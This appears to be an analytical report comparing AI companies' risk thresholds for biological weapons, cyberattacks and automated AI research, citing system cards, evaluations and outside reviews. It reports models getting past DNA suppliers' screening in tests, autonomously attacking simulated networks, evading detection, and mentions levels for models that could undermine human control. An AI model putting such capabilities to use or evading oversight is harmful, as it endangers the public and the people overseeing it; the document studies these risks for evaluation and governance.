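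Microsoft treats people with and without scientific training as separate cases. If tests show that a model gives science graduates meaningful help in making a known weapon, Microsoft and OpenAI would both grade it High. If later tests show that the model also helps people with no training, Microsoft would raise the grade to Critical and OpenAI would leave it at High. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention. The labels can also mislead outsiders, as when Fortune (2025) described High as OpenAI's "highest risk tier", although Critical is above it.

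Amazon's and Meta's thresholds require repeatable success. A model might raise a beginner's chance of making a weapon from almost nothing to 10%. Few people would call that reliable, so the model could stay below Amazon's threshold. But if seven beginners tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 52%. OpenAI's threshold has no such condition, so a 10% chance might be enough to meet it.

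All six companies describe the amount of help only with a word such as "material" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies must therefore use their own judgement, that this makes their results harder to compare, and that an agreed definition would be useful. It recommends combining several kinds of test because a single result is unlikely to be conclusive, but says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

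### Which year to compare with

Companies that agree on everything else can still classify the same model differently if they use different baselines. In an invented example, beginners score 20 out of 100 on a planning exercise using the tools of 2021, 30 using the best AI models of 2023, 50 using the free models available today, and 60 using a new model. The new model triples the 2021 score and doubles the 2023 score, but improves on today's score by only a fifth. If three companies each use a different one of these baselines and all require at least a doubling, the two with fixed baselines would find that the model crosses the threshold, and the one that compares it with current tools would not.

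Under a moving baseline, if each new model is only slightly better than the free ones already available, no model ever provides much uplift, even as beginners become steadily more capable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and sees a fixed baseline year as a protection against it, but warns that a fixed year may become too rigid as the surrounding risks change.

Fixed baselines are also harder to reproduce each year. To measure uplift over a 2021 baseline in a trial held now, organisers would have to keep the comparison group away from AI-written search results and everything published since 2021. Companies can reuse scores from an earlier comparison group, but that group may differ from the new participants in more than the tools they used.

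### The thresholds in 2026

Google has since moved further from the other wordings. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) sets the critical level at uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale". It measures the added harm against a baseline without generative AI. This is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, which predates ChatGPT.

Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. A model could therefore give novices real help and stay below Google's level if Google thinks hardly any of them would use it for an attack. The same model could reach OpenAI's High level, which depends only on what the model enables a novice to do.

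Google also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google grades a model without considering what else is on the market. When a model reaches either level, however, Google may take other companies' models into account in deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. Releasing Google's model adds less risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and poorly protected.

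Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The definition no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and only the higher threshold still has a comparison year, 2023.

OpenAI's wording was still in force in summer 2026, although the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

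### Similar models, different grades

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, designed for models that cross the lower weapons threshold. It called the step "precautionary and provisional", because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined the evidence behind that decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) and compared it with what seven other companies had published.

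Anthropic ran ten kinds of biological test on Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), these included long virology tasks, tests of knowledge, questioning by experts, and a trial in which people attempted a task with and without the model. In the trial, people without the model scored 25% on average, and Anthropic treated five times that baseline as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. They could not tell from the system card whether the scale goes higher, or why Anthropic chose five.

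OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini a month earlier. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4, but found only four biological tests for the two OpenAI models. According to Fortune, OpenAI's executives said in June that they expected coming models to reach the High level soon, which implies that the existing ones had not. So within a few weeks, two models of roughly equal general ability ended up on different sides of similar thresholds.

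This is the best evidence that differences between models do not fully explain the verdicts, but it is limited. Models with similar general ability can differ in biology, and nobody published o4-mini's result on Anthropic's trial. Ho and Berg found that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model performs on another company's tests, except on public question sets where the best models already score near the maximum. Outside bodies had tested models from several companies, but not often, and sometimes without naming them.

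The companies also differed in how much they relied on sets of questions with fixed answers, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low score on such questions is good evidence that a model offers little help, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions is easier than getting an experiment to work. A company that relies mainly on questions therefore has less evidence for judging the risk once its models score well.

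The later decisions of 2025 are also hard to explain by capability alone. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level. Gemini 3 Pro was newer and, by general measures, more capable, so the grades would have been reversed if they had depended only on general ability. It may have been weaker at biology. But Google also had a different threshold, different tests and possibly a different rule for handling doubt, and the published verdicts are not enough to determine which of these factors led to the different grades.

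Some companies gave no risk classification. Ho and Berg knew of no published biological testing by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek as of June 2025. Readers could mistake an untested model's lack of a classification for a low one.

### Scores and verdicts on newer models

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show that scores and verdicts are only loosely connected. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, lists the score that the company would consider notable on each test related to the lower threshold. It also compares Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

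| Test | Notable score | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Opus 4.8 passed two of these marks and narrowly missed the third, but Anthropic has no rule for classifying a model from such a result. By default, it applies ASL-3 or stronger protections to models like this. According to the card, when the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic may examine less closely whether a model has crossed it, because the answer matters less to the overall risk.

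The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and the tests for it compare models with specialists. In one test, Opus 4.8 had to learn from a small set of unpublished biological data, predict further results and propose new designs. An outside company had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of this group at prediction but did not reach the 75th at design. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient", so a poor result is a reason to think the model is below the threshold, but a good result does not show that it is above.

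Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the higher threshold because it was weak in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. This assessment relied more on experts' impressions than on scores. The company then used that decision to grade other models. Since Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it and held no new trials with people. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summed up the same reasoning for the previous model, writing that Anthropic was comfortable with Mythos "and this is weaker".

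Grading by comparison saves time and is often reasonable. The teams in the ammonia project also agreed more on how to rank the risks than on how large they were. But if the verdict on the strongest model is wrong, every verdict based on it may be wrong too.

Models also rank differently on different biology tests. On one test of getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed this result to automated grading that wrongly penalised a sensible approach by Mythos Preview, and said it did not rely on the test for its decisions. That explanation is plausible, but it means that staff had to decide which result to discount after seeing the scores. Another company might have kept the result or fixed the test first.

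In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having the abilities described by the lower threshold and again judged that it fell short of the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it added protections against that danger even though it had judged the model to be below the higher threshold.

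Opus 5 received the same two grades in July, and Anthropic later found that Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold either. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 was no more capable than the company's most advanced models and scored below Opus 5.5 on most tests, so its clearance again depends partly on the finding for a stronger model.

### Acting on doubt or waiting for proof

A company may apply stronger safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold, or only once it can show that the model is above it. If two companies follow different rules and both estimate a 30% chance that the same model is above the threshold, only the one using the first rule will apply the safeguards. Their published decisions will then look like a disagreement about the model's abilities.

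Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. In the same article, they concluded that Anthropic was largely right to apply safeguards to Opus 4 as if it could, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. A reader who applies the second rule could accept all their evidence and still reject the safeguards.

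Whether a company must prove danger or prove safety matters more in biology than in most fields, because much of the evidence will always be missing. Companies cannot ethically ask volunteers to make and release a weapon, so they test parts of the process instead. Sceptics argue that the hardest parts are hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, which written tests barely measure. A company that requires proof of danger can point to any untested step and conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold, while the same gap prevents a company that requires proof of safety from ruling out a crossing. Better tests would reduce this disagreement, but practical laboratory studies are expensive. They can also overstate the risk if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if they allow much less time than a determined attacker would take.

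Anthropic wrote the cautious rule into its policy before it tested Opus 4. In October 2024, according to the policy's changelog, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Its staff could not make that case for Opus 4, so Anthropic applied the safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has called for an argument that risk is low. That argument can rest on safeguards as well as on a model's limits, so a company can make it without deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

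OpenAI also followed the cautious rule with GPT-5, and again when it later announced that it "cannot rule out" its Critical level for cyberattacks. Google's position is less clear. Its framework sets an alert threshold below each critical level, which leaves a margin for error. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold. Google includes the words "we cannot rule out" in its definition of another level, for models that could evade human control, but not in its definition of the biological level.

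Under ISO 26262, assessors at every carmaker are supposed to choose the higher class when they have reasonable doubt. AI developers have no shared rule like this, though one would be fairly easy to write. Each company would still decide how much doubt is reasonable, as carmakers do. But companies could at least publish whether the evidence shows that each model has crossed the threshold, and whether it rules that out. Readers could then tell whether a "no" was confident or uncertain.

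As models improve, a company that acts on every doubt can rule out danger less and less often, and soon all its leading models carry the same precautionary grade. The grade then no longer separates a model that might help slightly with biological weapons from one that would help a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum intended the threshold mainly to prompt further assessment or safeguards. An early warning is useful for that purpose even if it is often wrong, but it is much less useful as a measure of danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found the biological evidence too limited even to support a common numerical minimum.

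### A reworded threshold

Anthropic has had to interpret its own wording of the higher threshold. It replaced the definition on May 26, 2026, two days before it published the Opus 4.8 card.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts | Replaces scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team need not recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists |
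| What the weapon could do | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Damage comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |

Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It believes that earlier models fall below the new threshold for the same reasons it placed them below the old one. On its policy updates page, Anthropic says it revised the wording "to better track the threat model of concern".

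There is a good case for the new text. Read literally, "significantly help" could cover any model that saves a team of experts a few months of reading, some of which earlier models could already do. If the team could have built the weapon anyway, saving it time matters less than giving it an ability it lacked. The new wording specifies the obstacle, a shortage of a few hundred people, which gives testers something more definite to look for. It is also stricter in one respect, since a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now counts, whereas the old text required far greater damage.

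The new wording is more lenient in the other respect. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that an unprotected Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the first half of the old definition. Mythos 5 might still have stayed below the old threshold, because the definition also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. But there would have been a serious argument under version 3.1 that the model crossed the threshold, and that argument is much weaker under version 3.3. Anthropic's assurance that the two versions give the same answers covers only the models it had graded before the change.

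A company that rewords a threshold as its models approach it asks outsiders to trust its account of what the threshold originally meant. The Protean engineers faced a similar choice when they decided whether "exposure" meant the hours a car spends in a workshop or the hours a mechanic spends there. They also had to guess at the purpose of a text, but they had not written it and could not change it to fit their answer.

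Anthropic had less to gain from the lower classification than it may seem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company promises at least its ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Crossing the higher threshold would commit it to extend those protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect them. Anthropic expects that the whole industry would probably also need security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing a model, but it does not promise to adopt this more expensive measure alone.

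Even so, outsiders could check the claim that the change was only a clarification if Anthropic graded Mythos 5 under both versions and published both results with its reasons. If the results matched, the new wording would be a clarification in practice as well as in intent.

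## How AI developers read the cyberattack threshold

Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, three months before it reworded its higher biological threshold. The other large developers kept a cyber threshold, but their wordings differ more than those for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares six companies as of January 2026, before Anthropic dropped the category.

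| Company and level | Who attacks | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Finding new, valuable security flaws and automating attacks that use them |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Sophisticated, destructive attacks, which the model significantly enhances or automates |
| Google | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" |
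| Meta | The model itself | Taking over a well-protected company network, or exploiting critical flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them |
| Microsoft (High) | People with low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft (Critical) | People with low skill, or well-resourced experts | For the unskilled, exploiting major flaws; for experts, new strategies against hardened targets |
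| OpenAI (High) | Not specified | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI (Critical) | The model itself | Working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from only a general goal |

The Forum sees two ideas behind most of these wordings. A model is dangerous if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. The companies weigh these ideas differently, so a model that was very good at teaching people to carry out attacks but poor at carrying them out itself would be more likely to cross Amazon's or Microsoft's thresholds than Meta's. Meta also has a level for widespread economic damage through scams, so a model good only at fraud could cross that level and probably none of the others.

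"Hardened" means strengthened against attack, but the companies do not say how strong the defenses must be. One tester might call a network hardened when its software is up to date, and another only when staff are watching it for intruders. The Forum found limited agreement on what counts as good security practice. "Significant" help is also undefined, as it is for biological weapons.

### Capabilities and outcomes

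OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google's cyberattack threshold, like its biological one, depends on expected harm. Anterola and colleagues call these capability-based and outcome-based thresholds. They think the two describe roughly the same harm, but point out that a model can meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google's.

For each kind of attack, they calculate expected harm as

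yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The added harm is the total harm with the model minus the total harm without it. In an invented example, a model can break into reasonably hardened company networks by itself, which doubles an attacker's chance of success.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
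| No generative AI | 1,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Few attackers use the model | 1,000 | 20% | $1 million | $200 million |
| Many attackers use the model | 10,000 | 20% | $1 million | $2 billion |

This model meets OpenAI's High level no matter how many people use it, because the ability to automate such attacks is enough. Google's framework gives no figure for "severe scale". If the threshold were $1 billion of added harm, the model would be far below it with few attackers ($100 million) and above it with many ($1.9 billion). Two Google teams with identical test results could therefore classify the model differently because they expected different numbers of attackers.

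Outsiders can check a capability-based threshold more easily than an outcome-based one, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests. An outcome-based threshold is closer to what people care about. It can also account for defenders, who use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. A company that uses only a capability-based threshold has to consider that benefit separately when it decides on safeguards.

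Even people who study the frameworks classify them differently. The Frontier Model Forum lists Google's threshold as capability-based and only Meta's as outcome-based. However, Meta's first cyber level, the automated takeover of a well-protected network, reads much like OpenAI's High threshold.

Carmakers also combine three estimates in a HARA, but they record a class for each. If two firms disagree, a reader with both analyses can see whether they differ on severity, exposure or controllability. Google could make its cyber decisions similarly transparent by publishing its estimates of attempts, success and damage, even as rough ranges.

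### Google's tracked levels

Google introduced tracked levels on April 17, 2026, to cover harm that is significant but not severe. In a note added that day to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company said it wanted to find less extreme risks sooner. Unlike a critical level, a tracked level does not require a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

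Google set only two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that could undermine human control. It set no tracked level for cyberattacks and left the wording of its critical level for them unchanged. A model that could do significant but not severe damage through cyberattacks therefore reaches no level at Google, even if OpenAI would grade it High.

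Google may later add tracked levels for other risks, but a cyber level would narrow the gap with OpenAI only if Google also defined its terms. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, criticises the company for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in the weapons levels. Without a clear distinction, two assessors who expect the same damage could choose different levels.

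### The threshold Anthropic dropped

Anthropic never finished its cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, described the worrying capability but said that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present". The Frontier Model Forum's table leaves out that caveat, which makes it look as if Anthropic had a threshold like everyone else's. Version 3.0, which took effect eleven days after the Forum published the table, dropped the cyber category. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still has thresholds only for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI systems and automated research.

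Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview the same day, according to the model's system card. In tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The shared date doesn't show that one decision influenced the other, and a complete policy rewrite takes much longer than a day. But Anthropic's main policy had no cyber rule just when the company needed one for its new model.

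Anthropic has no cyber criteria in the policy that guides its decisions on catastrophic risk. However, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, describes a tiered system for evaluating models against several risks, including cyber offence.

The two documents also define catastrophe differently. The compliance framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in financial damage, while the Responsible Scaling Policy is about dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would be catastrophic under the first definition but probably not under the second. This may partly explain why cyberattacks appear in only one of the documents.

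### Two models on the same simulated network

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both on a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test, a 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model gets ten attempts, and the institute counts how many it completes.

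The institute's results changed between rounds of testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports one completed attempt in the institute's tests before release, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two. In May the institute published newer results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, after receiving a later version of Mythos Preview.

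| Results | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 | Not named |
| The institute's first results | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The institute's May results | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (later version) |

GPT-5.5's two completed attempts and Mythos Preview's six come from different rounds, so comparing them would exaggerate the difference. The gap between the models was one attempt in the first round and three in May. Even a gap of three could be luck, because two models that each had a 45% chance of completing an attempt would still end up at least three apart in about a quarter of such comparisons.

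The later version of Mythos Preview was probably better at long attacks, though. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation before. On shorter expert-level tasks, the two models were about equal. Digital Watch gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That difference of 2.8 percentage points is much smaller than the margin of error of about 16 points that OpenAI's card gives for a similar figure.

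Epoch AI notes that sceptics used similar scores like these to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence itself and found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

OpenAI graded GPT-5.5 High for cyber capability. Mythos Preview did at least as well in tests of long attacks, but it received no cyber grade because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The wording of the policies is enough to explain the different classifications, without any difference in test results.

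The simulation could not have determined OpenAI's grade for GPT-5.5. Its network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly protected company networks once it had access to them. OpenAI's threshold refers to reasonably hardened targets, and even completing all ten attempts would not have shown that the model could attack such targets.

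The results also depend on how much computing the tester uses. The institute let each model process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a company that stopped its own tests earlier would measure weaker performance from the same model.

### How OpenAI arrived at High

A model can also reach OpenAI's High level by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks. The evidence for this was stronger. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including web browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. The model found credible weaknesses and in some cases gained limited control over the program. It did not produce a complete working attack, mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI counted this test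 as evidence that the model had reached the High level but not the Critical one.

The security company Irregular, an outside tester, also thought that GPT-5.5 might remove some obstacles to large-scale attacks by automating this kind of work. But it still saw limits in real-world attacks, where the attacker must also avoid being noticed. In Irregular's tests, the model succeeded in 92% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, but in only 54% of attempts at tasks that involved evading detection.

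The same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on how testers count success. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 of its own simulated networks and counted a network as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 14. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass such a test about 81% of the time. Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 longer scenarios (64%) at least once, but that the model's average success rate was 26%.

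The first figure is the better one to grade by when an attacker can try again without being caught, because the attacker needs only one success. The second is more useful when defenders are alert and may shut the attacker out after the first failure. The companies' thresholds do not specify which situation to assume, so two firms could agree on the wording and the data and still reach different grades.

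Outside testers also formed different impressions of how much GPT-5.5 had improved. Experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation who questioned the model found it marginally more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model. In the British institute's simulation, GPT-5.5 completed the attack, which the earlier model never did. GPT-5.5 also scored better on the US centre's automated tests, so the testing method probably explains some of the difference.

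OpenAI's grade is partly a precaution, as it was in biology. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls High "a conservative deployment posture" that early warning signs can trigger. GPT-5.5 Instant soon became the first model in OpenAI's Instant line that the company treated as High for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated May 5.

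### GPT-5.5 under other companies' wordings

The published results for GPT-5.5 allow a comparison of how each company's threshold wording would classify the same model. The comparison is rough, because only OpenAI has officially graded the model and the other companies might want different evidence. The table uses the January 2026 wording for every company except Anthropic.

| Threshold | Likely grade for GPT-5.5 | Reason |
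|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Crossed | OpenAI's own decision |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not crossed | OpenAI's own decision; no complete attack on hardened software |
| Microsoft, Critical | Arguably crossed | Irregular found significant help for novices in finding and exploiting flaws |
| Amazon | Uncertain | Substantial help for moderately skilled people, but weaker results on new flaws |
| Meta, network takeover | Not shown | The institute's simulated network was poorly defended |
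| Google | Unknown | Depends on forecasts of attacks and damage |
| Anthropic's policy since February | No grade | No cyber threshold |

The Microsoft row is the most surprising because Microsoft's Critical level includes meaningful help for a low-skilled person in identifying and exploiting major flaws, and Irregular's finding comes close to that description. OpenAI's Critical level requires far more, either working attacks on many hardened systems without human intervention or whole new attack strategies. A model could therefore be rated Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI, as with biological weapons.

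Mythos Preview might have been classified differently. Anthropic describes the model as exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, which resembles the first half of OpenAI's Critical level. That level also requires the model to succeed against "many" hardened critical systems and with flaws "of all severity levels", so Anthropic's description isn't enough to classify it. Anthropic could settle the question by assessing the model against OpenAI's text and publishing the result.

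The companies' own test results would be a poor substitute, because the companies seldom use the same tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited for cyber skills. Only two have been cited by more than one company, and one of them, SWE-bench Verified, measures ordinary programming. Even when companies share a test, they may give their models different tools and instructions, which the Forum says makes results hard to compare.

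### Similar actions under different rules

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, for use in cyber defence, and stated in the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A few days before the announcement, it had clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it remained free to take precautions the policy did not require, such as pausing development.

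OpenAI acted under a formal rule and imposed a milder restriction. It released GPT-5.5 to the public but limited most users' access to its hacking capabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that when an ordinary user asks the model to exploit a vulnerable website, it refuses or explains how to repair the site, while security experts in OpenAI's trusted access programme get more detailed help. The restrictions suggest that Mythos Preview was the more dangerous model, although the grades alone would suggest that GPT-5.5 was.

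Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in June, when it released one new model in two forms. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, to a few trusted partners.

Google's framework could also lead to a restricted release without a published grade. Google normally assesses a new frontier model against its critical levels before first releasing it outside the company. It may skip that assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible staff judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview might qualify for this exception.

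A company that acts without a threshold can respond to a danger its policy failed to anticipate, as Anthropic did. But acting once does not commit it to act again, when a competitor may be about to release a similar model without restrictions. OpenAI's High level commits the company to safeguards before release for every model that qualifies, although OpenAI can rewrite that commitment.

The difference between the rules matters more for newer models such as Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level in September 2026. Anterola and colleagues had found in July that neither Google nor Anthropic had an equivalent cyber level, which is one reason they thought a common minimum was feasible only at about the High level. If either company had a model as capable as Astra, it could describe the danger and restrict access, but it had no equivalent level to assign.

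## How AI developers read the threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have a threshold for automated AI research. The danger is less direct than with weapons or cyberattacks. If AI systems speed up work on their successors, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can build defences against them, and the new models may be harder to understand and control. Anterola and colleagues think nobody can yet model how this would lead to harm, because it has never happened. The companies therefore define the threshold by the pace of their research or by the staff a model could replace.

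| Company and level | What it measures | Compared with | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pace of progress | The pace expected without significant help from AI | Twice as fast, plausibly because of automation |
| Google, acceleration | Pace of progress | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster after Google has used the model |
| Google, automation | Staff replaced | Any Google team that works on improving AI | The model does all of the team's work at about the same cost |
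| OpenAI, High | Staff added | Researchers' output in 2024 | Like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability or pace of progress | For pace, OpenAI's progress in 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months |

Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.2 of its policy (April 2026), and the company was still applying the factor of two in August. Google's comes from version 3.1 of its framework (also April 2026), and OpenAI's comes from its 2025 framework, which it is rewriting.

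None of these thresholds depends on the share of research tasks that a model can complete. A company can use that share as evidence, but it then has to argue that completing those tasks would let the model replace research staff or speed up research to the degree the threshold specifies.

Three of the levels measure pace, but against different baselines. In an invented example, a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index in 2024. By 2026 it has bought enough extra chips to gain 15 points a year without help from AI, and with that help it gains 25. Progress is 2.5 times as fast as in 2024, but about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The company is below Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. It may have reached Google's acceleration level, depending on what "substantially" means.

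The levels also differ in how early they can give a warning. Google's acceleration level applies only once the company has used a model and progress has sped up, so a model that could transform research stays below that level as long as Google's researchers don't use it. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so the company can act before the doubling happens.

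### Staff surveys and a factor of two

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

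Even an accurate survey of staff productivity would not show how much AI had sped up research. In the system card for Mythos Preview, staff estimated that the model made them around four times as productive, but Anthropic's policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes people four times as fast at everything else, the project still takes 6.25 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.6. A company that measured staff productivity would therefore put its speed-up well above a factor of two, while one that measured how quickly it finished projects would put it below two.

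In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

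A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. When a carmaker's exposure figure falls that close to the border between two classes, the carmaker is supposed to choose the higher one. Anthropic's threshold has no such rule for borderline results, although it requires only that the automation be a "plausible" cause.

METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with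 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's baseline is the pace without AI's help, not the past pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase to 1.9 times the past pace, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and its actual pace is about 1.6 times that. The ends of the confidence interval give about 1.4 and 2.1 instead of 1.6. METR's central figures therefore put Anthropic below its threshold on a strict reading of the wording, and almost exactly at it if the comparison is with the past.

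The 80% figure is open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed around the time it introduced reasoning models in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models show no such jump until late 2025. Both companies may have benefited from the same advance in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises solving problems, with Anthropic making the advance later than OpenAI. METR also thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't weigh the two explanations properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

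Google's framework also lets it judge the AI research levels partly by how much its own work has sped up, because Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. For weapons and cyberattacks, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. There appears to be no public account of Google's judgement about AI research on a 2026 model that is nearly as detailed as METR's.

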